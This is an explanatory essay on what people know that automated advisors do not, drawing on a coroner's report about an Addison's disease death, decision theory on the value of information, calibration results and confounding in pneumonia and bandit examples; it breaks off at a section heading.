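# When the Person Knows What the Automated Advisor Does Not: Information Asymmetry, Recommendations and Trust

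## What does a person know that an automated advisor does not?

An automated advisor is a computer system that recommends an action or makes a prediction and leaves the decision to a person. Pilots, doctors and ambulance call handlers work with such systems, and many people now bring similar questions to conversational AI. The advisor computes its recommendation from the data it receives. The person may know a fact that those data don't include, and sometimes that fact changes which option is best.

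Consider someone with Addison's disease who falls at home. In this illness the adrenal glands make too little of the steroid hormones that carry the body through an injury, so the patient lives on replacement medication and needs more of it straight after a serious fall. Without the extra dose an adrenal crisis can follow, and it can kill. David Mason, who was 82 and had Addison's disease, broke his hip in a fall in March 2022 and died of an adrenal crisis less than two days later. The assistant coroner, Nicholas Lane (2023), in *David Mason*, a report meant to prevent further deaths, described a gap in the software behind the emergency line. Even when a caller mentioned both Addison's disease and an injury, the sequence of questions on the handler's screen did not go on to the risk of a crisis or to the extra steroid. The handler could hear the fact, but the script had no place for it. (This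 gap is not what the inquest blamed for the death. Lane named too little steroid from medical staff as a contributory factor, and listed the call script among several concerns for the future.)

### Advisor, operator and the two asymmetries

The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and decides. This role is easy to assign on a flight deck. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a diversion aid that rates nearby airports on factors such as runway, weather and remaining fuel and recommends up to three, and the pilots choose. Its data describe the airports and the routes to them, so a captain who hears from the cabin crew that a passenger has a heart condition has private information, meaning a fact relevant to the decision that only one of the two parties has. The role is harder to assign in an emergency call, because it is split between the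 handler, who follows the script, and the caller, who decides what to do until help comes.

Information asymmetry is a difference, in either direction, between the facts available to the operator and those available to the advisor. It is easy to confuse with capability asymmetry, a difference in how well the two process the same facts. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) separates them with a simple model in which each party takes in information, processes it and produces a decision. Two decisions can differ because the parties have different information or because they process it differently. A radiologist who has talked with the patient has information that no software can extract from an X-ray. If both have only the X-ray, and the software detects a faint variation that the radiologist misses, the difference is in capability.

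A rough test that follows from the model is to supply the missing fact and see whether the decision improves. In Mason's case, the hospital's decisions probably would not have improved, because his diagnosis was already known. Lane found that no clinician involved in his care appreciated what Addison's disease and a broken hip together required, and that some took the word "unwell" in the ambulance guideline to mean visibly ill, for instance with an infection. The problem at the bedside was therefore mostly one of capability. The call script is harder to classify because it lacked both the input and any rule that would have used it. The two gaps tend to occur together, since designers seldom write rules for data they do not collect.

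Information asymmetry is different from a conflict of goals. Economists usually study it between parties whose interests diverge, such as a seller who knows a car's faults and a buyer who does not, and much of their theory concerns how to make the better-informed party reveal what it would rather hide. But a caller with Addison's disease and the ambulance service both want the caller to live, so neither gains if the service doesn't know about the disease. The information is left out of the decision for a more ordinary reason than deliberate concealment.

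### Four kinds of fact

Some of what people know is medical, such as Addison's disease, the passenger's heart condition or a drug allergy. These facts change slowly, so recording them once where the advisor can read them could be enough for years.

Other facts are available only to people on the spot, who can see, hear or feel them. When a trauma team treats a badly injured patient, its members call out their findings. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in such emergencies, found these spoken reports hard to track and liked having a system that displayed them for review. Several also thought the system's recommendations lacked nuance, because many factors can affect a decision during a resuscitation. One surgical resident worried that even the summary alone might emphasize the wrong item or play down information it had not been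 given. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same difficulty in child welfare, where call workers rely heavily on what callers tell them, but none of that information reaches the algorithm.

A person may also know about events that happened after the system's data was recorded. British ambulance services have used "red flags", notes in their systems that warn crews of a patient's condition. According to the Pituitary Foundation's *What is red flagging?*, these flags were attached to an address, not to the person. A family that moved last month knows that its flag is still on the old address, but the ambulance service doesn't, and nothing about the old entry looks out of date.

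The last kind of knowledge consists of aims and limits that nobody entered into the system. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* again provides the example: patients tell physicians what they want from treatment, and physicians often take this into account without writing it down. Suppose a patient would accept a shorter life in exchange for staying out of hospital. A system with a perfect record of her body would still lack this preference, which, unlike the other missing information, changes what counts as a good outcome. Her goals and those of the system's designers do not conflict in the economist's sense, since the designers would gladly serve her aim if they knew it.

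### Why the system lacks them

Sometimes the designers considered the question and left it out, which is how NHS England (2023) defended the script in its reply to the coroner. The software, NHS Pathways, supports every call to the 111 advice line and more than half of the English ambulance services, and most of the people who read out its questions have no clinical training. The questions are meant to rule out dangerous causes, starting with those that threaten life. NHS England argued that adrenal insufficiency (the shortage of adrenal hormones that occurs in Addison's disease) is uncommon among injured callers, that extra questions would delay or confuse everybody else, and that patients with the condition usually know what to do. The software does ask about the condition when a patient is unconscious, once the ambulance is on its way, and then offers advice on the emergency steroid kit.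 That question is on a different branch from the one that a conscious man with a broken hip would reach.

The first two reasons are reasonable. Every question delays every caller by some seconds, and this one would help very few of them. The third looks weaker because it leaves the task to a person who may be old, in pain and on the floor, or to a neighbour who has never heard of the disease. Lane also noted that severe ambulance delays make advice to take an extra dose more valuable, since the patient may wait for hours. In June 2023 NHS England promised to monitor the evidence and change the system where appropriate.

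Families meanwhile work around the script. *Making a 999 call* (2022), a form from SPEG, a Scottish children's hormone network, tells them to answer the handler's standard questions and then not to let the call end until they have given the adrenal warning. The instruction is sensible, but it makes a frightened parent solely responsible for passing on the information.

Other information is missing for technical or economic reasons. Hemmer and colleagues observe that much of what people use has never become digital data, because no instrument captures it or because capturing it would cost too much. An automated advisor can detect the smell of smoke in a cabin only if someone buys, installs and maintains a sensor. Privacy also limits what an advisor has. An airline does not hold its passengers' medical files, and few passengers would want it to. Stored information also has to be maintained,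 and the Pituitary Foundation reports that ambulance services lack the resources to manage large numbers of flags, and that large numbers increase risk.

A system can also lack information because people do not fill in the field provided for it. InquestIQ's *Margaret Huntley* (2024), a copy of another coroner's report, records evidence that family doctors can ask the ambulance service to place an alert about steroid insufficiency on its system. The coroner was concerned that too few doctors knew this and that they did not routinely request alerts.

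Finally, people may not say what they know because they do not realize that the system lacks it. In many settings, decision-makers do not clearly know which information the algorithm receives, according to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022). A pilot who believes that the diversion aid already takes the sick passenger into account has no reason to mention her or to adjust the aid's recommendation because of her.

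Designers cannot list in advance everything an operator might know. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models this formally. An algorithm has a full set of recorded facts about a case, *x*, and chooses which of them to show to a person. The person also observes something private, *X_H*, and the designer may not know what it contains or whether it contains anything. The paper proves that for a "sophisticated" person, roughly one who draws the correct inferences from what the algorithm chose to show, the worst case is an empty *X_H*. A display that is optimal for someone with no private information is therefore also the safest choice when the designer does not know what the person knows. Intuitively, an ideal reasoner can always ignore an extra fact, so having one never hurts. The theorem does not show whether real operators handle extra facts as well as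 an ideal reasoner would, which is an empirical question.

### The asymmetry runs both ways

The automated advisor may also have information that the person lacks. A driving assistant may use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which Hemmer and colleagues give as an example of data that a driver cannot access while driving. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) illustrates the machine's private information with a patient's genome, which a medical algorithm may have but no doctor could survey in full. The paper adds that the person does not know which recommendations the machine considered and dropped. A pilot who sees one airport at the top of a list cannot tell from its position alone whether the second was nearly as good or far worse.

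So an operator and an advisor can disagree without either having made an error. The captain may be thinking of the passenger's heart problem, while the system's recommendation is based on a runway closure that the captain has not yet read about. The disagreement alone does not show which fact matters more.

### The broken leg

The standard example of decisive private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether clinicians or statistical formulas make better predictions about people. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table of past behaviour gives a certain professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly drop the estimate to nearly zero.

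The table's 90 per cent is a fair summary of the professor's Fridays, and would still be fair over the next hundred. But broken legs are so rare that the table has no entry for them, and when one occurs, it settles the outcome whatever the rest of the table shows. The term "broken-leg case" now means a case in which a rare and decisive fact outside a formula's inputs makes its prediction wrong. Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 paper on when we should use our heads instead of the formula.

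He did not champion intuition, though. His main comparison gave the clinician and the formula the same data, and the record heavily favors the formulas. He granted that a clinician might notice something unusual that the formula missed but insisted, as Recht stresses, on checking such guesses statistically too. That check, which still applies to every claim to special knowledge, means collecting the occasions on which people claimed to have spotted a broken leg and counting how often they were right.

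Recht also points out that far more information is machine-readable now than in 1954, since electronic health records hold detailed notes and language models can process them. An automated advisor can now use some of the information that only Meehl's clinicians had, but it can't take into account a leg broken this morning until somebody records it.

Ilan Yaniv and Robin Hogarth gave the argument its modern form in 1993. People had long disputed whether human judges or statistical models predict better. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposed that the answer depends on how much contextual information there is and whether people and models have equal access to it. Meehl's main comparison had set aside this information asymmetry by design.

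### Reliance, override and appropriate trust

Reliance is how far the operator's decision follows the advice. An override is a decision by the operator against the recommendation. Appropriate trust rises and falls with how good the advice is for the case at hand, not only with how good it is on average. This is one of several definitions of appropriate trust, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found no single definition in the field.

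*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Researchers use "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice and "underreliance" for rejecting right advice. Both terms depend on whether the advice was right, which can be hard to judge when the person has private information. If a captain passes over the recommended airport for another because it is beside a cardiac hospital, a log that holds only runways, weather and fuel will make the decision look like a rejection of good advice.

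## Why can the advisor's best recommendation be worse for the case at hand?

In an invented example, a passenger falls ill in flight, and an automated advisor, the router, recommends which of two hospitals to divert to. Hospital A is near and treats general emergencies. Hospital B is farther away but has a cardiac team. One ill passenger in ten is having a heart attack, and the router's data doesn't show which one. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

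| | No heart attack (9 in 10) | Heart attack (1 in 10) | All ill passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.915 |
| Hospital B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Better hospital for each group | 0.95 (A) | 0.85 (B) | 0.940 |

The router can only compare the averages, which are 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915 for A and 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.895 for B. It therefore picks A, and no rule that uses the same data could do better. But a captain who knows that this passenger is having a heart attack can disregard the nine in ten who are not. This passenger's chance is 0.60 with A and 0.85 with B, so following the router lowers it by 0.25.

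The average loss across all ill passengers is much smaller. Someone who always knew about heart attacks would choose A for nine passengers and B for the tenth, averaging 0.940. Without that knowledge, the average is 0.025 lower, which is the one passenger's loss of 0.25 spread over ten people. An airline that reviewed only average results could reasonably regard the router as nearly perfect.

### Why an extra fact cannot hurt on average

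The same reasoning works for any decision. Write $Y$ for the facts that settle how things turn out and $u(a,Y)$ for how good the result is if the decision is $a$. The advisor observes $X$. When $X=x$, its best recommendation is the action with the highest expected value given $x$ alone:

$$a^*(x)=\arg\max_a \; E[u(a,Y)\mid X=x]$$

The operator also observes $Z$. In the example, $X$ is the news that a passenger is ill, $Z$ is whether the illness is a heart attack, and $u$ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, so the expected value of $u$ is the chance of a good outcome.

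Now hold $x$ fixed and sort the cases into groups by the value of $Z$. Each group contributes to an action's average its share of the cases times the action's expected value within it:

$$g(a,z)=P(z\mid x)\;E[u(a,Y)\mid x,z]$$

The advisor cannot tell the groups apart, so it has to use one action for all of them, and the best it can achieve is $\max_a \sum_z g(a,z)$. The operator can use a different action in each group, which gives $\sum_z \max_a g(a,z)$. Within any group, the best action does at least as well as the advisor's action, because the advisor's action is one of the options. Adding up over the groups gives

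$$\sum_z \max_a g(a,z)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_z g(a,z)$$

The difference between the two sides is the value of information, the gain in expected outcome from learning $Z$ before deciding. For the two hospitals, the left side is 0.855 + 0.085 and the right side is 0.855 + 0.060, so the difference is again 0.025.

The difference is zero exactly when one action is best in every group. If A had a cardiac team too, it might be the better hospital whether or not the passenger was having a heart attack. In that case, the captain's news would lower the passenger's estimated chances but have no value for this decision, because it wouldn't change the destination.

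In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to choosing a tax regime. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse, since the government could still pick the same regime everywhere.

Philosophers came to this result through a puzzle about evidence. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer the probability of a win given everything she knows to the probability given only that the champion jockey is riding. Each number is correct relative to its own evidence, just as 0.915 and 0.60 are both correct for the passenger at hospital A. I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", which contains the proof above. He argued that she should prefer the better-informed probability because she can expect to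 do at least as well by acting on it as by acting on the other. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

Good's proof is about whether to collect new evidence, but it also applies to the captain, who already has her evidence and only has to decide whether to use it. Good treated what a person already knows as a kind of record, and looking something up in it as one more free observation.

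The statistician David Blackwell asked more broadly when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than a second if a statistician with the first can match any expected losses attainable with the second, whatever actions and losses are at stake. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the first result could imitate the second, if necessary by adding random noise. Others soon proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

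Anyone who has both $X$ and $Z$ can ignore $Z$ and decide using $X$ alone, so having both is at least as good as having only $X$ for every decision. The theorem does not rank $Z$ alone above $X$ alone, so a captain who knows about the heart attack but has missed a runway closure may well choose worse than the router. The mathematics supports using both sets of facts to decide, which is a weaker claim than "the person who knows more about the patient should decide".

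Blackwell's comparison also limits what an explanation can contribute. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation of a recommendation is a "garbling" of the inputs and the recommendation, so it cannot change the choice of a rational person who already has both. A captain who has not seen the inputs may learn some of them from the explanation, but it won't include the heart attack.

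### What the proof takes for granted

Good's result is about expected outcomes, so a person can follow it and still be unlucky. Of every hundred heart-attack passengers who go to B, fifteen do badly, and some of those might have done well at A. The proof also depends on several conditions, some of which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*.

The person must revise her probabilities correctly and then act on them. People make errors in both steps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who counts shared evidence twice can make worse decisions with an informative signal than without it.

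Finding out must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

The information also has to be free, in time as well as money. Suppose the crew could check every ill passenger for a heart attack before the captain chose an airport. In the invented example, the check is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the average passenger's chance of a good outcome by less than 0.025. If heart attacks occurred in one ill passenger in a thousand, that limit would fall to 0.00025, although going to A would still lower the affected passenger's chance by 0.25. NHS England's defence of its call script rests on this reasoning, but it doesn't justify disregarding a fact that a caller volunteers. The caller has already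 taken the time to supply it, so the service only needs a way to record it.

Finally, the person who learns the fact must not have an opponent. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, note that more information in a game can change how everyone plays, which can help or hurt a player. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, in which seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. The first player can commit to an aggressive move because the second player will see it and have to adapt. People in an emergency usually share a goal, so this condition normally holds there. It would be less likely to hold if passengers learned that complaining of chest pain could get them to a city they preferred.

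Ahmed and Salow add a stranger exception, which concerns inexact observation. Suppose an unmarked clock has one hand and sixty possible positions, and a glance narrows the hand's position to three adjacent ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so "even" now looks 67 per cent likely, and a bet on it that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar looks attractive. That bet loses, and the same reasoning leads to a losing bet at every other position, so a person who foresees this should refuse to look. The example assumes that people cannot tell exactly what their own evidence is, which philosophers dispute, and that they treat the three positions as about equally likely. Ahmed and Salow discuss objections to both assumptions. Cabin observations such as a grey face are also inexact, but the clock example depends on an unusual pattern in which every even position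 has odd neighbours and every odd position has even ones, and nothing suggests that signs of illness share that pattern.

### How strong must a suspicion be?

Captains rarely know that a passenger is having a heart attack. They have a report of chest pain, or a worried relative. Let $p$ be the probability of a heart attack after taking such a sign into account. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.95 − 0.35*p* at A and 0.90 − 0.05*p* at B. The two are equal when 0.05 = 0.30*p*, so B becomes the better choice once *p* passes 1/6, or about 17 per cent. That is far below an even chance. An unnecessary trip to B costs only 0.05, while a necessary one gains 0.25, and in general the break-even point depends on just these two stakes:

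$$p^*=\frac{\text{loss from a needless override}}{\text{loss from a needless override}+\text{gain from a justified one}}=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.25}=\frac{1}{6}$$

Converting the probabilities to odds makes it easier to see how strong a sign must be to justify an override. A probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9, and one in six is odds of 1 to 5, so the sign must multiply the odds by more than 9/5, or 1.8. By Bayes' rule, the multiplier is how often the sign appears in passengers with a heart attack, divided by how often it appears in the other ill passengers. The next table, also invented, compares four signs.

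| Sign appears in heart attacks | In other illnesses | Odds multiply by | Chance of heart attack given the sign | Better hospital | Value over all ill passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% | A | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | B | 0.0015 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% | B | 0.018 |
| 100% | 0% | no limit | 100% | B | 0.025 |

The weakest sign raises the chance of a heart attack from 10 to 14 per cent, but it has no value here because it never changes the decision. The next sign is just strong enough to change the decision, and acting on it gains almost nothing. Only the stronger signs recover most of the loss caused by the router's missing fact.

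The more harm a needless override would do, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. If B were so far away that passengers without a heart attack had a chance of only 0.80 there, a needless override would lower their chance by 0.15. The break-even probability would rise to 37.5 per cent, and a sign would have to multiply the odds of a heart attack by more than 5.4 to justify an override.

The value of the missing fact also depends on how close the router's choice between A and B is. In the example, it peaks at about 0.042 per passenger, when exactly one ill passenger in six has a heart attack. If heart attacks are rarer, fewer people need B. If they are more common, the router switches to B even without the fact, and the passengers who would have done better at A are worse off.

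Several signs together can justify an override even when none would alone. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a diagnostic system each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy patients. After one alarm the chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent, but if both raise an alarm it is 83.1 per cent. If treatment makes sense only when disease is more likely than not, the two sources are useful only together.

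That calculation requires the two alarms to be independent given whether the patient has the disease. Similarly, the captain's test requires the sign to add information that $X$ does not already contain. Suppose the router's data included the passenger's age, and the captain suspected a heart attack mainly because the passenger was old. The router's one-in-ten figure would already reflect age, so the correct multiplier would be 1.

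Even a careful captain could seldom run this test on a recommendation alone. She would need to know what chance of a heart attack the router's figures are based on, and how the hospitals compare for patients who are having one and for those who aren't. A message that recommends A includes neither, and adding "91.5 per cent" helps little.

### Calibrated, and wrong for the passenger

An advisor is calibrated if, when it reports a probability $p$ for cases it treats alike, the event happens in a fraction $p$ of them. The router is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it sends 10,000 ill passengers to A with a stated 91.5 per cent chance of a good outcome. Of the 9,000 without a heart attack, 8,550 do well, and of the 1,000 with one, 600 do. That makes 9,150 good outcomes, exactly as forecast. But for the passengers with a heart attack, the forecast should have been 60 per cent. An auditor would need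 a record of who had a heart attack to find this discrepancy, and the router's data don't include one.

A larger model would not find it either. Any model that uses only $X$ gives the same number to passengers with the same $X$. The best possible number is the true probability given $X$, which the router already reports. A better model helps only if the old one missed a pattern in its data, such as a link between age and heart attacks in a system that records age. Amin and colleagues represent this limit by dividing the evidence about a case into many small cues. A system can access some of them, such as historical records and test results, but not others, such as certain physical observations made in real time. In their model, a more capable system combines more of the cues it can access, until it has used them all. To improve further, it needs a new kind of input, such as data from a sensor.

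An advisor can even be more confident in the option that is worse for the case at hand. Suppose that on another route the nearest hospital is C, which is smaller than A and even closer. Passengers without a heart attack have a 0.97 chance there, and those with one have a 0.50 chance. The router's confidence, correctly calculated, is 92.3 per cent for C and 91.5 per cent for A, but C is the worse hospital for a passenger with a heart attack.

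Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove a general version of this. They assume that a sensible person follows a monotone policy, meaning that she never becomes less willing to act when the advisor's confidence or her own rises. They show that there are infinitely many situations in which the advisor's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy. This can happen even when the advisor reports the exact probability given $X$. That probability is an average over people's private information, so once that information is fixed, it may be wrong or rank cases in the wrong order.

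The proposed remedy is a property called human-alignment. Suppose neither the advisor's confidence nor the person's is lower in a second case than in the first. Under perfect alignment, the true probability is not lower in the second case either, and some monotone policy is then the best policy. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the advisor separately at each level of the person's confidence. This requires the person's confidence as an input, so some information about the private fact enters the calculation as a single number.

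*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) supports this idea with an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with help from an AI model whose alignment the researchers could adjust. Players tended to decide better when alignment was higher, and recalibrating the model against the players' own confidence improved both alignment and results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make the best policy more efficient to learn. A card game involves far fewer kinds of private information than a sick passenger's case, so the size of the benefit in other settings is unknown.

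*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that no fixed rule for pooling the probabilities of two calibrated parties is safe. In yes-or-no classifications, even a modest guarantee, that the combined answer is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, can be met only by always deferring to the same party, apart from cases in which one party is completely certain.

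Combining two sets of predictions can make them less accurate, as a made-up ward of ten patients shows. A doctor and a program each give five patients an 80 per cent chance of being ill and the other five a 40 per cent chance. Both give 80 per cent to the same four patients, all of whom are ill. Each also gives 80 per cent to one patient to whom the other gives 40 per cent, and both of these patients are healthy. Both give 40 per cent to the remaining four, two of whom are ill. The doctor and the program are each perfectly calibrated, and if each calls a patient ill when the estimated chance is above 50 per cent, each is right about seven of the ten. Averaging their estimates gives the two disputed patients 60 per cent, so the combined rule calls both ill and is right about only six of the ten. Using the more confident estimate for each patient gives the same result.

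Averaging fails because calibration describes each party's errors separately and leaves out how those errors coincide. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods rely either on independent judgments or on data about how both parties' predictions relate to outcomes. The break-even test is possible in the hospital example because the example assumes knowledge of the second kind, about how a heart attack changes the chances at each hospital. However, a party that is both calibrated and completely certain can safely overrule the other, as in the broken-leg example. Near-certainty doesn't guarantee this, because a party that says 95 per cent may be right far less often in the cases where the other disagrees.

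Judging individual decisions by their outcomes raises a related problem. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice was correct, lacks a proper statistical basis. They instead compare the expected payoff of a person's decisions with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. The two standards lead to different judgments about the passengers with heart attacks. Sixty of every hundred who go to A do well, and a reviewer looking only at outcomes would count the router's advice as correct for all sixty. The reviewer would also count a captain's decision to divert to B as a mistake for the fifteen in every hundred who do badly there.

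## How does information missing from the data distort what the advisor learns?

Unlike the router in the two-hospital example, an advisor that learns from records of past decisions may have incorrect averages, because the people who made those decisions often acted on facts that nobody wrote down. The records then mix the effect of each action with the effect of the unrecorded fact that prompted it.

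### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published results from the project in 1997. One program learned readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

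Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule described a true pattern. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than the general population. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the case, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and so reach a doctor sooner.

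Suppose that pneumonia kills 10 per cent of patients without asthma, 5 per cent of asthmatics who get intensive care and 20 per cent of asthmatics who don't. If every asthmatic in the records had intensive care, the records contain only the 5 per cent death rate for asthmatics, and an advisor trained on them will rate asthmatics as lower risk than other patients. If it then sends asthmatics home, their death rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

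The usual test of a model would not reveal the problem. Developers hold back part of the records and check the model's predictions against them, and in those records 5 per cent of asthmatics die, exactly as predicted. The prediction is correct for patients who receive the care that doctors gave at the time. But the hospital is deciding whether to change that care, so it needs a different number:

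$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=0.05\qquad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\,do(\text{home}))=0.20$$

The notation *do*(home) means that somebody sends the patient home regardless of what the doctor would have chosen.

A more accurate model learns the misleading pattern just as well. The project's best models were neural networks, which on one dataset scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight, scored 0.77. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients, because it knew several ways to repair the asthma error but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the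 asthma pattern too, but anyone could see and change its weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause.

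One proposed repair is to delete the asthma term. With the invented numbers, the model would then predict the ordinary patient's 10 per cent risk for an asthmatic, which is still only half the risk an asthmatic would face at home. The other repair is to have an expert change the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. That could be accurate, but the expert would have to find the size of the increase outside the records, because they include no asthmatic who went without intensive care.

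### Hidden reasons and missing outcomes

In the asthma case, the dataset had 46 features, from age to chest X-ray findings, but none described the treatment patients went on to receive. Adding treatment to the data would help, but the advisor could still be misled. Suppose some doctors had sent home the asthmatics who looked well and could speak in full sentences, and that 4 per cent of those patients died, compared with 5 per cent of those in intensive care. The patients at home would have done better because they were less ill to begin with, but an advisor comparing the two death rates would rate home as safer.

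How ill the patients looked is an unobserved confounder, a factor missing from the data that influenced both past decisions and their outcomes. Confounders can also make a treatment look better than it is. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), imagine doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. Those patients eat better and would have recovered without the drug, so it appears to cause recoveries that are due to their diet.

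Records can also have selective labels, meaning they show outcomes only for the cases that people chose to treat or release. A court learns whether a defendant offends on bail only if the judge grants bail. Released defendants may also differ from detained ones in ways that the files don't record, so their outcomes are an unreliable guide to what the detained defendants would have done, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't fix this.

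Random assignment would solve both problems, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how ill a patient looks and puts some patients of every kind in each group. But as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to randomize patients' care to get better data.

The data sometimes reflect doctors' judgments that nobody recorded. In the pneumonia data, patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can indicate kidney damage, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for people who appeared healthy, so a missing result partly revealed the doctor's impression of the patient. A doctor's choice of treatment can reveal much more about such impressions.

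### A gambler's choice as evidence

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl demonstrate this with an invented casino that has two slot machines. Gamblers unknowingly choose between them based on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The casino knows this, and its machines use sensors to lower the odds of winning on whichever machine the gambler is inclined to choose. The four situations in the table are equally common.

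| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers, assign them to machines at random and find that each machine pays out exactly 30 per cent of the time. Gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15 per cent of the time on either machine. So neither the experiment nor the records of ordinary play give any reason to prefer one machine. Standard learning algorithms look for the machine with the better average, so they do no better than choosing at random.

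However, half of the gamblers about to play machine 1 are sober with the lights off, and half are drunk with the lights blinking. On machine 1 they win 15 per cent of the time, the average of 10 and 20. On machine 2 they would win 45 per cent of the time, the average of 50 and 40. For gamblers about to play machine 2, the rates are reversed. A gambler who notices which machine she is inclined to play, and then plays the other, triples her chance of winning.

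An advisor can work out the 45 per cent without knowing who is drunk or what the lights are doing. Half of all gamblers prefer each machine, so half of those whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 had wanted it anyway, and the records of ordinary play show that such people win 15 per cent there. The average for everyone sent to machine 2 was 30 per cent. The other half, who had wanted machine 1, must therefore have won

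$$\frac{0.30-0.5\times 0.15}{0.5}=0.45$$

The calculation needs both the observations from the casino floor and the results of the inspectors' experiment. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call the first kind of information seeing and the second doing. The 45 per cent belongs to a third kind, imagining, because it describes how a gambler who is about to play machine 1 would fare on machine 2.

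In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times than a player who always chose the better machine. An algorithm that accounted for the gambler's inclination won about 11 fewer times, and one that also started from the records of ordinary play won about 1 fewer.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, applied the idea to a simulated clinic. At each visit, a physician sees a patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, and decides whether to give a drug. An automated agent has a complete and correct model of how the drug works but, for privacy reasons, receives only the hormone level. The agent's total health score was about 12,160, nearly the same as the 12,147 from choosing at random. The physician alone scored only 4,649. When the agent also received the physician's intended decision, its score rose to 19,650.

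The best policy in the simulation was always to do the opposite of what the physician intended. Her decisions were bad, but they depended on mood and wealth, so the agent could learn something from them that it had no other way to learn. An operator's judgment can therefore be valuable to an advisor even when following it would be a mistake. Both examples are deliberately extreme, since the person picks the worse option every time. They prove that bad judgment can be useful in this way, but not how often it is.

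Conversely, *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) notes that a person who can see only part of a system's data can treat the system's recommendation as evidence about the rest.

### Asking the doctor first

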